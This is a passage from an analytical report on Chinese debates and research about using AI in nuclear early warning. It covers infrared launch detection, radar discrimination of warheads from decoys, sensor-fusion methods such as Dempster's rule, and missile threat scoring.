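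Even with sound data, officers may not know how far to trust the result. One passage in Su and Yuan's collection says that people are unlikely to believe an AI system that cannot explain its instructions. The Bulgarian report *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети* says that Chinese researchers in the *New York Times* review had the opposite worry, that commanders might trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. The same officer could make both mistakes, perhaps ignoring an unexplained alert in a quiet year and deferring to the next one during a war scare.

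The two Chinese military institutes that warned in 2026 about AI amplifying false information also feared, according to Al Bayan, that rushing to rely on AI could lead commanders to make catastrophic decisions based on inaccurate machine assessments. Their study is hard to evaluate because La Nouvelle Tribune does not name the institutes.

Zhang Gaosheng of the China Institute of International Studies, a think tank under the foreign ministry, gave a less technical warning. He argued in the Chinese news outlet *The Paper* in April 2025 that AI in nuclear command, control and communications would increase the risk of escalation. His article is evidence that foreign policy experts, as well as soldiers, worry about the subject.

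### Which mistake is worse?

Supporters and critics both accept that software can sort data faster than people can. Su and Yuan found what seemed to be a general consensus among policy experts, academics and some PLA officers that AI should only assist in strategic command and that people should make the final decision.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about which error to fear more. Supporters worry that a commander will recognise a real attack too late because the evidence is buried among thousands of other reports, while critics fear a clear and confident warning of an attack that is not happening. Those who consider an American disarming strike a serious possibility will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack, but anyone who thinks an accidental war is more likely will want the machine to be slower to raise the alarm.

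A few disputes are about facts. Jia and Wang deny that AI will make Chinese missiles much easier to destroy, but many of the researchers in the *New York Times* review fear that it will. La Nouvelle Tribune points out that the review does not show that AI can already locate Chinese missiles, especially mobile or hidden ones. How much easier AI would make the missiles to destroy depends on sensors, weapons and geography, and better evidence could in principle settle the dispute.

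Chinese authors also disagree about whether AI can tell real warnings from false ones. The *Journal of Intelligence* article treats this ability as one of AI's benefits. An author in Su and Yuan's collection argues that intelligent warning systems will make false alarms harder to catch and stop, which raises the risk of misjudgement. Peacetime experience can't resolve this on its own, because every alarm of a nuclear attack in peacetime is false. A system could have an excellent record by rejecting them all and still fail to recognise a real attack.

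Chinese authors differ on whether AI would give leaders more time or less, often because they are writing about different countries' AI. A Chinese program that sorted warnings faster would give Chinese leaders more time. An American program that found Chinese launchers faster would leave them less, as would the claimed American ability to decide in 90 seconds. The two claims would conflict only if China's own software hurried its leaders into deciding.

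Chinese opinion in 2025 and 2026 seems to favour using AI as an aid while warning against relying on it too much. An author in Su and Yuan's 2023 collection went further, urging nuclear powers to ban AI from nuclear command and control. The military institutes' 2026 warning, at least as the press describes it, is about hasty reliance and does not call for a ban. *PLA Daily* has long assured readers that AI cannot replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts the PLA can keep that promise.

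The evidence for these two years is thinner than the number of Chinese publications suggests. The 2021 article still makes the clearest argument for using AI to sort nuclear warnings. Foreign readers know the 2026 warnings about AI mainly from accounts of one newspaper's review, which was mostly about American AI. China Brief described the Chinese debate in 2025 as active and ongoing.

Xi Jinping and Joe Biden, then US president, agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. *China Brief* notes that a state could keep that promise and still use AI in many other parts of its nuclear system, including to process early warning data. Philip Reiner of the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, told the *New York Times* that nobody is handing launch decisions to AI, but that AI will now influence all the information leaders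 use to decide whether to launch.

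## How would algorithms detect a launch and identify what is flying?

Warning of a missile attack begins with a bright point in a satellite's infrared image, followed some minutes later by radar echoes. For about twenty years, Chinese engineers have published methods for interpreting both, only some of which use machine learning. Most of the papers concern missile defence, but a nuclear warning centre would need to answer many of the same questions.

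### Telling a rocket from a fire

Li Wenjie and colleagues (2021) explain that warning satellites look for rocket exhaust mainly at wavelengths around 2.7 and 4.3 micrometres, where its hot water vapour and carbon dioxide radiate strongly. The same gases in the lower atmosphere absorb those wavelengths, so most heat from the ground never reaches the satellite and the Earth looks dark. The atmosphere also obscures the plume until the rocket has climbed above the densest air and any thick cloud.

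Several other things can look like a plume. *A Review of False Alarm Suppression Technology for Infrared Early Warning Satellite* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2020) lists sunlight reflected by ice crystals in high cirrus cloud, forest fires, hot factories, the exhaust of fighter aircraft, and glare from snow, desert or calm sea. The Moon and passing spacecraft also reflect sunlight at the wavelengths the detectors respond to, and they can move across the satellite's view much as a missile does. Li Wenjie had already devoted a paper to these objects, *Radiation characteristics analysis of space false alarm sources for infrared early warning* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2019).

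Five of the review's six authors worked at the Air Force Early Warning Academy in Wuhan, where Li was a doctoral student, and the sixth belonged to PLA Unit 95806 in Beijing. They are well placed to know what problems warning crews face, but every incident they describe involves an American or Soviet system. In September 1983, sunlight reflecting off high cloud triggered a false warning of an American missile attack from a new Soviet satellite. In December 1990, an American satellite misidentified a B-52 bomber as a missile. Image analysis could not have prevented two other false alarms on their list, which came from a training scenario that someone ran on the live system in 1979 and a faulty computer chip in 1980.

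Li and colleagues measure the problem with a false alarm rate:

FAR = N / T

Here N is the number of false alarms and T is the time the system has been running. The rate ignores missed attacks.

They also report that in 2014 the American SBIRS satellites recorded more than 8,000 infrared events, of which only 403 were missiles. That is about 22 events a day, of which roughly one was a missile. At that rate, a classifier that labelled 99 per cent of each group correctly would still mislabel about 76 harmless events as missiles in a year, more than one a week, and miss four real missiles.

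The review describes remedies for each stage of processing, from the detector to the operator's screen. Engineers calibrate the detector against the Sun, the Moon, cold space or a heated object of known temperature, because its pixels differ in sensitivity. Filters then remove random noise. A median filter, for instance, replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, which deletes isolated bright specks. From geosynchronous orbit a rocket is also a bright speck, so a poorly designed filter would delete it too. Next, software estimates the background and subtracts it. Older methods work well over open sea or desert but leave bright remnants where a scene mixes simple and complicated terrain.

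Machine learning has two uses. One is fault diagnosis, in which software compares the satellite's condition with years of past data and warns when a component is failing. The other is identifying false targets. Li and colleagues would build a library of known false sources from maps of hot spots and reflective surfaces, weather satellite data and predicted satellite orbits. Each entry would record when and where a source appears, its brightness and its shape. A classifier trained on this library would examine anything bright enough to raise an alarm. If it recognised a false source, it would alert the operators, who would make the judgement themselves.

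This design can lead an operator to dismiss an alarm, but it cannot find a missile that the detector missed. Its typical mistake would therefore be to label a real launch as a fire or a glint. A launch from Montana in wildfire season would be hard to classify, because the place and date would both fit the library's entry for a fire. The review surveys techniques and reports no test of such a classifier.

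Comparing brightness in two wavelength bands might help algorithms distinguish fires from rocket plumes. In their 2021 paper, Li Wenjie and colleagues found that most fire pixels radiated more strongly between 4.19 and 4.48 micrometres than in a second band, a pattern that rocket plumes did not share. A satellite that measures both bands could calculate the ratio between them, which is useful because it is about the same for large and small fires at the same temperature, even though the large fire is much brighter.

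### Finding a faint track

A missile that is still low in the atmosphere may be barely brighter than the noise in the image. Software can distinguish the two because a missile follows a smooth path while noise flickers at random. Suppose an image has a million pixels, and noise pushes one pixel in 10,000 above the alarm threshold. Each image then contains about 100 false points. If the software requires a second point within one pixel of the first in the next image, and a third within one pixel of the second in the image after that, noise will produce such a chain only about once in 12,000 sets of three images. The method delays detection by two images, and it does little to filter out sunlit cloud, which stays bright from one image to the next.

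Li and colleagues call this approach "detection before track". It is simple and common, but a faint missile may never cross the threshold in any single image, which would leave the software with no detections to join into a track. In "track before detection", the software instead adds up the brightness along many possible paths through a series of images and applies the threshold to each total. Over N images, a steady target's total brightness grows by a factor of N, while random noise grows only by a factor of the square root of N. Sixteen images therefore raise the target's signal-to-noise ratio fourfold.

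The number of possible paths grows very fast with each added image. If a target can move to any of nine pixels at each step, each starting pixel has about 43 million possible paths through nine images. Techniques such as dynamic programming discard most of them early. Li and colleagues judge that track before detection produces fewer false alarms and finds more real targets, but they warn that it needs so much computing power and memory that it can hardly keep up in real time. A faster processor can ease that limit, but the system must still wait for the sixteen images to arrive.

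Once the software has a track, it must estimate the missile's speed and direction when the engines stop, which largely determine where the missile will land. This is hard for multi-stage missiles because their acceleration rises as they burn fuel, drops when a stage falls away and jumps when the next engine starts. Yang, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *基于改进“当前”统计型的主动段弹道估计方法* ("Estimating boost-phase trajectories with an improved 'current' statistical model"), propose a filter that needs no prior knowledge of the missile. It adjusts its assumptions according to how quickly the acceleration is changing and responds when it detects a sudden jump. The team, from Northwestern Polytechnical University and the Beijing Electromechanical Engineering General Design Department, reports that in simulation the filter was more accurate than two earlier versions of the same model.

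*Study on Method for Simultaneously Tracking and Classifying Ballistic Missile in Boost* instead starts from an intelligence database of known missiles. A forward-based radar follows the missile while software runs several models of its motion at once, giving more weight to whichever best predicts the next measurement. The best model gives the missile's type as well as its path. This is more informative than the filter Yang and colleagues propose if the missile is in the database. A new missile might fit none of the entries, or it might fit one well enough to be misidentified.

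### What a radar can measure

How much detail a radar can see along its line of sight depends on its bandwidth, the range of frequencies in each pulse:

smallest detail = c / (2B)

Here c is the speed of light and B is the bandwidth. With a bandwidth of one megahertz, the smallest detail the radar can resolve is 150 metres, so a warhead appears as a single point. With one gigahertz it is 15 centimetres, so a warhead two metres long spreads over about thirteen cells. Engineers call the resulting strip of echoes a range profile.

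A narrowband radar can still do some sorting. Wei and Cai (2016), in *Narrowband Radar Ballistic Missile Target Recognition Technology Based on SVM*, use the track and the echo strength to separate the cluster of objects around the warhead from the cluster around the spent rocket body. Their program is a support vector machine, which draws the boundary between two groups of examples that leaves the widest gap on either side. The radar can then spend more of its time and energy on the warhead cluster and direct a wideband radar to it. Wei and Cai worked at the 38th Research Institute of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, the radar maker. Their use of machine learning is one of the more believable in this literature, because the program only has to decide which cluster to examine more closely.

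Separating the warhead from its decoys is harder. In *Ballistic target recognition based on micro-motion characteristics using sequential HRRPs*, Zhou and Yang (2013) of the University of Electronic Science and Technology of China in Chengdu point out that the two can have similar echo strengths in a narrowband radar. Like many other Chinese authors, they used small movements of the object itself to tell them apart.

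| Measurement | Warhead | Decoy | Debris |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Track | Ballistic path; air slows it only late in flight | Same kind of path in space; a light decoy slows sooner | Often drifts away from the cluster and slows early |
| Brightness over time | Small, regular changes | May match the warhead | Strong, irregular flashes |
| Range profile | A few reflecting points, typically along a cone | Similar if the decoy copies the shape | Varies; a spent stage is much longer |
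| Spin and wobble | Steady spin with a small, slow wobble | Often wider or faster, unless carefully balanced | Tumbling |

A warhead usually spins so that it enters the atmosphere nose first. If something nudges it as it separates from the missile, its axis also traces a slow cone, like that of a tilted top. Physicists call this precession. In the absence of air, its rate is:

wobble rate = (I₁ / I₂) × s / cos θ

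Here s is the spin rate around the long axis, θ is the tilt, and I₁ and I₂ are the object's moments of inertia (its resistance to turning) around the long axis and a sideways axis. The object's total mass cancels out of the ratio, so the ratio depends only on how the mass is distributed. For a cone two metres tall with a base radius of 30 centimetres, a solid body and an empty shell with the same spin and tilt would wobble at rates only about 11 per cent apart. A carelessly made decoy is therefore much easier to identify by its wobble than one that an enemy has shaped and spun to match a warhead.

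Radars can measure the wobble in two ways, one of which uses frequency. A point moving towards the radar raises the frequency of the echo by 2v/λ, where v is its speed and λ is the wavelength. At a wavelength of three centimetres, a point on the rim of the warhead moving at one metre per second shifts the echo by about 67 hertz, while the whole object, at seven kilometres per second, shifts it by about 467,000. The software has to remove the large shift before it can measure the small one, known as micro-Doppler. In *Research on the Discrimination of the Ballistic targets Based on MicroDoppler analysis*, a simulation study from Xidian University, Liu, Li and Du (2010) cut the echo into short slices and calculated the frequencies in each. When these frequencies are plotted against time, a spinning or wobbling point appears as a wavy line.

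The other way uses range profiles. As the warhead wobbles, the reflecting points on its nose and base move closer together and further apart along the radar's line of sight. *基于高分辨距离像序列的锥柱体目标进动和结构参数估计* ("Estimating the precession and structure of cone-cylinder targets from high-resolution range profiles"), by Yao, Sun and Ma (2013) of the Air Force Early Warning Academy, uses the largest and smallest separations to estimate the wobble and dimensions of a cone joined to a cylinder. The method requires no prior knowledge of the warhead's dimensions. Sun, Zhou and Xia (2017), in *HRRP cost function optimization method for ballistic missile feature parameter extraction*, find the wobble's period by measuring how closely successive profiles match, since the match rises and falls with each turn of the wobble.

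A single radar detects only movement towards or away from it, so it misses much of the wobble when the wobble's axis points straight at it. *Micro-Doppler Feature Extraction and Recognition Based on Netted Radar for Ballistic Targets* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2015) reviews work on networks of several radars, which is partly a response to this problem.

Infrared sensors can also help after the engines stop. *Infrared recognition technology and its development trend in the middle segment of ballistic missile*, by Dai, Xu and Zhao of the Academy of Equipment in Beijing, considers an object's temperature, infrared image and radiated intensity. A thin decoy balloon warms in sunlight and cools in shadow much faster than a heavy warhead, so temperature changes can help tell them apart. But an enemy could hide this difference by heating the balloon or insulating the warhead.

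### Phantoms and track residuals

A missile can create decoys electronically by carrying a jammer that records the radar's pulse and sends back delayed copies, which appear on the radar as additional missiles. These false missiles may have a realistic brightness, but their apparent positions do not exactly follow the path of a real object moving under gravity.

To detect the discrepancy, software fits the best possible ballistic path to the measurements and calculates the residuals:

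residual = measured position − predicted position

For a real object, the residuals should contain only random measurement error. When divided by the expected size of that error, they follow a bell curve, with about 95 per cent of them between −2 and 2. *Discrimination of ballistic active decoy using optimal orbit determination algorithm* (2010), by Rao, Zhao and colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), shows that a phantom's residuals follow a different pattern, though it describes the difference in motion as slight.

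*Identification of Ballistic Active Decoys Based on Time Invariant of Orbital Elements* (Yao, Wei and colleagues, 2012), also from NUDT and with a co-author at the South Sea Fleet's headquarters, uses the numbers that describe an orbit to identify false targets. These numbers stay constant for a real object coasting through space but drift for a false one. *Joint Tracking and Recognition Method for Ballistic Targets and False Targets* (2024) compares models of real and false motion while the track is still building up, so the radar can stop wasting pulses on false targets sooner.

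In *Ballistic missile target recognition technology based on track residuals*, Sun, Qin and colleagues (2026) simulate one radar, one warhead and six decoys, with all seven objects starting at a height of 140 km. Each decoy's velocity differs from the warhead's by roughly 80 to 120 metres per second, so within ten seconds even the closest decoy is about 800 metres from the warhead. The decoys form three pairs whose members differ in velocity by only about 1.2 metres per second, which makes them much harder to tell apart from each other than from the warhead.

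The warhead in this scenario moves at about one kilometre per second, compared with about seven for an ICBM. It is already falling and, ignoring air resistance, would land almost on top of the radar after about 134 seconds. The simulation therefore represents a short-range missile close to its target, which an air defence unit might face, and provides little evidence about a missile crossing the Arctic.

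Physical decoys also limit what residuals can show. In space, a balloon and a warhead follow the same equation of motion, so each fits its own ballistic path equally well and leaves the same kind of residual. Software can separate them only if its prediction includes something specific to the warhead, such as an assumed path or the way air will slow it down. Drag begins to affect even a light balloon noticeably only at a height of around 100 km. The simulated warhead takes nearly a minute to fall that far, leaving about 75 seconds before impact. An ICBM warhead would cover the last 100 km in less than a minute. That may be just enough time to choose a target for a short-range interceptor, but it is far too late for a leader deciding whether to launch missiles before they are destroyed.

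### Hand-designed features and deep learning

*Research progress on radar target recognition of ballistic missile* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls target recognition one of the core problems of missile defence and divides the field into traditional methods and deep learning. In a traditional method, an engineer who understands the physics chooses what to measure, such as an object's length or the period of its wobble, and a simple classifier sorts objects by those few measurements. If the program classifies an object as a warhead because it wobbles once every four seconds, an officer can ask whether that period is plausible. But the engineer may choose the wrong measurements, or noise may ruin them.

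A deep network receives something closer to the raw echo and learns its own features during training. In *Midcourse Ballistic Target Recognition Based on ResNet18-SVM* (2024), Yang, Wei and Zhang of Nanjing University use ResNet18, an existing eighteen-layer network designed for ordinary photographs, to extract features from images of echo frequency against time. A support vector machine then uses those features to classify each target as a warhead, heavy decoy, light decoy or debris.

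The researchers combined ResNet18 with a support vector machine because networks alone perform badly and unreliably on this task when examples are few. Adding the support vector machine raised the average recognition rate by 1.9 per cent over ResNet18 alone. The combined model's average precision across noise levels was 4.46 to 16.3 per cent higher than that of three other image networks, so the choice of network seems to matter more than the addition. But all the comparisons used simulated echoes, so they measured how well each network learned the simulator's output.

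Deep learning probably has the advantage when the echo contains more detail than an engineer can describe and there are many examples to learn from. Missile recognition meets the first condition much better than the second. An officer would also have only minutes to check the result, and the answer from a network with about eleven million weights is harder to check than a measured wobble period.

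### What the tests leave out

Simulated radar data usually come from combining two programs, as Yao, Sun and Ma did. One calculates how a motionless model of a warhead reflects radar from each angle, and the other calculates how the warhead turns and moves. The result may be very accurate for the modeled shape, but it can leave out whatever the programmers did not know, such as the surface details of a foreign warhead or the condition of its decoys after release.

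Few papers in the open literature use measured data. *Instantaneous Polarization Recognition of Ballistic Missile Targets* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2005), also from NUDT, tested its method on measurements of warhead-like objects. The method uses polarization, the direction in which the radio wave vibrates, and looks for features that stay steady as the object turns. Such measurements are better evidence than simulation because they contain real errors, but they describe only the objects the team measured.

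Infrared detection has more real data to train on than radar recognition does. Satellites can record thousands of fires, clouds and glints, as well as space launches, missile tests and missiles fired in conventional wars. The American SBIRS satellites recorded 403 missiles in 2014. China could collect similar data wherever its satellites have a view, so a classifier for plumes need not rely only on simulation. Its real training data would still include far more harmless events than American ICBM launches, and no examples of a large attack.

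New weapons cause a different problem. Many classifiers turn their internal scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

pᵢ = e^zᵢ / (e^z₁ + e^z₂ + … + e^zₙ)

Here zᵢ is the score for label i and n is the number of labels. The probabilities always add up to one, so a program whose only labels are warhead, heavy decoy, light decoy and debris will give a manoeuvring glide vehicle one of those four, perhaps with high confidence. Developers can add an "unknown" label or reject uncertain results, but they have to decide how much an object must differ from the known types before the program treats it as unknown. High accuracy on the four known types does not help with that decision. A more useful test would leave one type out of the training data and check how the program classifies it.

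### What software can speed up

The Pentagon puts detection at 90 seconds after launch and an alert at three to four minutes. Faster recognition could therefore save at most roughly one and a half to two and a half minutes at this stage. The real saving would be smaller, because some of that time is needed to collect enough images to establish a track and to send the data to the ground. Software cannot shorten the first 90 seconds much either, since the rocket has to climb into view.

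Identifying a missile by radar takes far more waiting than calculation. A trained network can label an echo in a fraction of a second, but a Chinese radar with a reported range of 4,000 km would see an ICBM only in roughly the last third of a half-hour flight, since a missile moving at seven kilometres per second covers that distance in about nine and a half minutes. The radar then needs time to observe the object. If a warhead takes four seconds to complete one wobble, the radar needs at least four seconds to measure the period, and longer if it is also tracking a hundred other objects.

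Automation could reduce analysts' work more than it reduces computation. An analyst may need minutes to compare a doubtful infrared source with fire maps, weather and satellite orbits, while a program could do it almost at once, which is a good reason to automate the search for false sources. The case for automating the separation of warheads from decoys is weaker where the aim is early warning counterstrike, because a leader mainly needs to know how many missiles are coming and from where, and an ICBM that releases decoys is very probably carrying a warhead too.

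## How would separate readings become one attack assessment?

A large attack would flood a warning centre with satellite and radar readings. Software has to work out which readings belong to the same object before it can combine them.

It starts by converting all the readings to one clock and one set of coordinates. A warhead moving at seven kilometres per second covers 3.5 km in half a second, so two sensors whose clocks differ by that much would put the same warhead in two places. The software then compares the gap between two positions with the errors it expects in them:

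d = |x₁ − x₂| / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

Here x₁ is where the radar finds an object, x₂ is where the satellite's track predicts it should be, and σ₁ and σ₂ are the typical errors in these positions. If the errors are 0.4 km and 3 km and the positions are 5 km apart, d is about 1.7. Programs commonly accept a match when d is below about 3, so the two readings could come from one object. But if another missile is flying 4 km away, the satellite's track may fit that one just as well, and the program could mix the data of two missiles. It could also miss a true match and count one missile as two.

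### Raw data, features and verdicts

Software can combine matched readings at three levels: the raw measurements, features calculated from them, or each sensor's own verdict.

Combining raw measurements keeps the most information. One satellite measures only the direction of a rocket's plume, but two can locate the rocket at the point where their lines of sight cross. In *Impact-point precision analysis of DSP ballistic missile early warning system*, Pan and Liu (2015) simulated two satellites of the American Defense Support Program both observing a missile's powered flight. They could predict the missile's impact point to an accuracy of 10 to 50 km, which is enough to tell an attack on Beijing from one on the western silo fields.

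Fusing raw sensor data can also reveal an object too faint for either sensor to report alone. It needs fast links and very precise alignment, and it suits sensors of the same kind, because software cannot simply add an infrared image to a radar echo. One badly calibrated sensor can spoil the combined estimate in a way that is hard to spot afterwards.

At the next level, each sensor's software extracts features such as an object's length, wobble period or temperature, and one classifier receives them all. This preserves the relationships between different sensors' measurements. For example, if an object wobbles like a heavy warhead but cools like a thin balloon, the classifier could flag the combination, even though neither measurement looks odd alone. However, the classifier needs training examples containing every sensor's features, and it may perform poorly when one sensor is missing.

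*Missile target type identification with Bayesian network* (Jiang and Li, 2011) addressed missing features. Warning satellites collect a missile's features one by one, in an unpredictable order, and some of the features depend on each other. Jiang and Li used a Bayesian network, a diagram of which facts influence which others, with probabilities attached. A version that allowed for unreliable readings improved identification by 7.35 per cent in simulation. Engineers at China Electronics Technology Group Corporation's 38th Research Institute are also working on combining features for air defence. *A classification and recognition method based on multi-feature fusion for missile targets* (Wang and Wang, 2024) applies this approach to cruise missiles, air-to-ground missiles and guided bombs, because the usual methods rely heavily on height and speed.

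In verdict-level fusion, each sensor has its own classifier, which passes on only a label and a score. This requires sending very little data, works for very different kinds of sensors, and lets an officer see each sensor's result. But it discards the reasons for each result, so a radar's score of 0.6 for "warhead" doesn't show whether the radar had a clear echo of an ambiguous object or a noisy echo of an obvious one.

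Chinese military researchers have worked at this level for more than twenty years. In *Data Fusion Based on Spaceborne Electronic and Imaging Reconnaissance Information* (2003), Wang, Fan and colleagues from NUDT and an institute of the PLA's former General Staff Department combined data from satellites that intercept radio and radar signals with data from satellites that take pictures. They reported better location and recognition in simulation using evidence theory, which later papers on ballistic missiles also adopt.

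### Dempster's rule

Evidence theory, also called Dempster–Shafer theory, differs from ordinary probability in letting a sensor leave part of its belief uncommitted. A radar that cannot decide may assign 0.3 to "unknown", meaning that the object could be anything on the list. Dempster's rule combines two such verdicts:

m(C) = [sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs that agree on C] / (1 − k)

k = sum of m₁(A) × m₂(B) over all pairs that contradict each other

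In these formulas, m₁(A) is the share of belief that the first sensor gives to label A, and m₂(B) is the share that the second gives to label B. Each sensor's shares add up to 1. C is what A and B have in common, and m(C) is the fused belief in C. For example, "warhead" and "unknown" have "warhead" in common, because "unknown" includes the possibility of a warhead. The conflict, k, is the total weight of the pairs that cannot both be true, such as "warhead" and "decoy". The calculation discards those pairs and divides the weights of the rest by 1 − k so that they add up to 1.

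Suppose the radar assigns 0.6 to "warhead", 0.1 to "decoy" and 0.3 to "unknown", while an infrared sensor assigns 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3. Multiplying every pair gives nine products:

| | Infrared: warhead 0.5 | Infrared: decoy 0.2 | Infrared: unknown 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Radar: warhead 0.6 | 0.30 warhead | 0.12 conflict | 0.18 warhead |
| Radar: decoy 0.1 | 0.05 conflict | 0.02 decoy | 0.03 decoy |
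| Radar: unknown 0.3 | 0.15 warhead | 0.06 decoy | 0.09 unknown |

The conflict is 0.12 + 0.05 = 0.17, which leaves 0.83. The "warhead" products add up to 0.63, and 0.63 / 0.83 is about 0.76. Dividing the other totals by 0.83 gives 0.13 for "decoy" and 0.11 for "unknown".

The fused belief in "warhead" is higher than either sensor's own figure, whereas a plain average would be 0.55. The increase makes sense if the two sensors' readings are independent. If someone entered the radar's reading twice, as though it came from two sensors, the rule would raise the belief from 0.6 to 0.82 without any new information.

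### When sensors contradict each other

The rule can fail badly when sensor readings strongly conflict. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to "warhead" and 0.01 to "debris", while the other assigns 0.99 to "decoy" and 0.01 to "debris". The readings overlap only on "debris", where the product of the two values is 0.0001. The conflict is therefore 0.9999, and the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − 0.9999 to get 1. It returns debris with complete certainty, although both sensors rated debris very unlikely. In a warning centre, this result would be a reason to ignore an object that one sensor had rated almost certain to be a warhead.

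Moving just 0.05 from each sensor's highest-scoring label to "unknown" prevents this. The combined result is then 0.48 for "warhead", 0.48 for "decoy" and only 0.01 for "debris". The problem therefore comes partly from overconfident classifiers.

Li Changxi, then at the Air Force Early Warning Academy, and his co-authors Zhou and Lin proposed a different remedy in a 2015 conference paper, *A new method of ballistic mission target recognition*. Their method sorts the sensors' readings into those that agree and those that conflict. Dempster's rule combines the readings that agree. For the conflicting readings, an "expert knowledge base" supplies new figures based on the characteristics of known targets, intelligence reports, and the location and performance of each sensor. Dempster's rule then combines the two results.

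The tests use five sensors, three labels (warhead, decoy and other) and one made-up set of readings for each of four cases. In the mildest case, all five sensors rate "warhead" highest, and Dempster's rule alone gives it a belief of 0.984. In another case, four sensors rate "warhead" highest, but the fifth assigns it zero and gives 0.9 to "decoy". Because the rule multiplies the sensors' values, that single zero reduces the belief in "warhead" to 0. The leading label becomes "other" at 0.754, although no sensor rated it highest.

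The table gives the belief in "warhead" in the three cases where the verdicts seriously conflict. Murphy's rule averages all the verdicts before combining them, and Yager's rule assigns the conflicting belief to "unknown".

| Case | Dempster | Yager | Murphy | Expert trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two sensors contradict each other completely | No result | 0 | 0.949 | 0.952 |
| One sensor rules out a warhead | 0 | 0 | 0.759 | 0.971 |
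| Two sensors rule out a decoy and one rules out a warhead | 0 | 0 | 0.924 | 0.964 |

Li Changxi and colleagues conclude that their method is the best, but its results depend heavily on expert figures that are assumptions. In the middle case, the experts replace a verdict of 0 for "warhead" and 0.9 for "decoy" with 0.75 for "warhead" and 0.1 for "decoy". In the last case, they replace three of the five verdicts. The two remaining sensors give a fused belief in "warhead" of only 0.60, and the experts raise it to 0.96. If the experts' final estimate had favoured "decoy" as strongly as it favoured "warhead", the same readings would have been judged a decoy, with a belief of about 0.66.

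The design also lets the knowledge base use the fused result from the agreeing sensors. The rule then combines the knowledge base's answer with that same fused result, so the agreeing sensors would in effect count twice.

Every test also treats "warhead" as the right answer, so a method does better simply by assigning it higher confidence. Murphy's rule gets the same answers without any experts. The paper justifies siding with the majority by arguing that most sensors in a mature defence system will agree. That is reasonable when one sensor is broken or jammed, but a good decoy would fool several radars in the same way, and the paper does not test that case.

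The choice of sensors suggests air defence more than nuclear warning. One of the five is "identification friend or foe" equipment, which relies on a coded reply from an aircraft, and another picks up a target's own radio and radar signals. A warhead would normally send neither the reply nor the signals. The list includes no satellite that detects launches.

The authors say that how to set expert trust is an open problem, along with the method's robustness and speed. They returned to expert trust in a follow-up, *Target Recognition Method of Ballistic Mission Based on Experts Trust* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2016), which develops the knowledge base in more engineering detail and proposes two ways to weight the experts' knowledge.

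Other Chinese researchers have tried to keep the contradiction visible. *Target Identification Method for BM Based on DSmT* (Jin, Lan and colleagues, 2013), from a project with some military funding, uses Dezert–Smarandache theory. This theory can assign belief to contradictory combinations such as "warhead and decoy at once". In the debris example, it would assign about 0.98 of the belief to that combination, so an officer would see that the sensors disagree.

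Yager's rule has the same merit. In the case with the single veto, it assigns 0.9985 to "unknown", which Li Changxi and colleagues count as a failure to identify the target. An air defence crew with seconds to choose a target may well agree, but "unknown" could be more useful to a national leader than any label.

### Fusing over time

A sensor usually takes many readings of the same object. *Integrated Target Discrimination Model in Missile Defense System* proposes missile defence software that weights each recognition method by its reliability and its agreement with the others, then uses evidence theory to update the result as new readings arrive. In simulations, this suppressed occasional anomalous results.

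Li Changxi, Zhou and colleagues (2017) address the same problem in *TemporalSpatial Sequential Fusion Recognition Method of Ballistic Missile Target*, using a "fuzzy" neural network to combine several features from several sensors. Fuzzy logic allows a measurement to belong partly to more than one category, so an object might count as "cooling fast" to a degree of 0.7 and "cooling slowly" to a degree of 0.3. The network uses these degrees to produce a recognition result for the present moment. The software merges that result with the next moment's and repeats the process until the combined result passes a recognition threshold, then outputs a decision. The team reports that an experiment confirmed the method was effective and resistant to noise.

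The stopping rule lets the radar spend less time on easy objects and more on hard ones, which is useful when it has a hundred objects to watch. But treating each look as independent evidence is dangerous. Suppose a radar gives the result from the worked example (0.6, 0.1 and 0.3) on every look, and Dempster's rule merges the looks. The belief in "warhead" rises from 0.60 to 0.82, then 0.92, then 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, the object would be identified as a warhead after four looks, even though each look alone gave that belief only 0.6. Repeated looks do average out random noise, but a decoy that fools the radar once will probably fool it on the next three looks too.

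Fusion also interests people who work close to real missile tests. Richter and Tom describe a paper by Xue Guibin and three co-authors on the design of a complete system for recognising ballistic missiles, which would fuse data from several sensors to make detection faster and more automatic. The four belong to PLA units 63618 and 63615, and an American study of PLA organisation assigns units 63610 to 63618 to the Korla complex. The paper runs to only three pages in a general technology journal, so it can hardly contain a full design or a serious test. It is better evidence of what Korla staff want than of what they have built. Korla also tests missile defences, so the system may have been meant for choosing targets to intercept.

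### Scoring the missiles

Threat assessment is meant to show a commander which missile to deal with first, since a label such as "warhead" does not show this. *Progress in military target threat assessment research* (Song, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a review from NUDT, bases the assessment on the target's intent and capability and on the battlefield situation.

*Weapon-Target Assignment Optimization Based on Multi-attribute Decision-making and Deep Q-Network* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2022) sets out a full method for scoring each missile on five indicators: the importance of the place it will hit, the time left before impact, its greatest height, its speed when the engines stop, and its radar cross-section (how large it appears to a radar). The lead author worked at Hangzhou Dianzi University, and one co-author at the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology, which develops rockets and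 missiles.

The software begins by converting each indicator to points. Experts at a higher headquarters grade the importance of the predicted impact area, with low numbers for the most valuable places. The formula is:

points = 1 − 0.1 × grade

A missile heading for a place graded 0 scores 1.0, and one heading for a place graded 9 scores 0.1. A missile also scores higher if it has less time to impact, a higher speed or a smaller radar cross-section. A hypersonic weapon flying at 75 km scores 0.89 for height, about twice as much as a short-range ballistic missile that climbs to 225 km.

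Next the software divides each missile's points by the total for all the missiles. In the paper's example of ten missiles, the points for importance add up to 6.7, so the missile with 1.0 has a share of about 0.15.

The five indicators then need weights. Experts compare them in pairs, judging on a scale from 1 to 9 how much more one matters than another, and a standard procedure called the analytic hierarchy process turns the comparisons into weights. The authors consider this too subjective, so they add a calculation based on how much the missiles differ:

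eⱼ = −(1 / ln n) × sum of (zᵢⱼ × ln zᵢⱼ) over all n missiles

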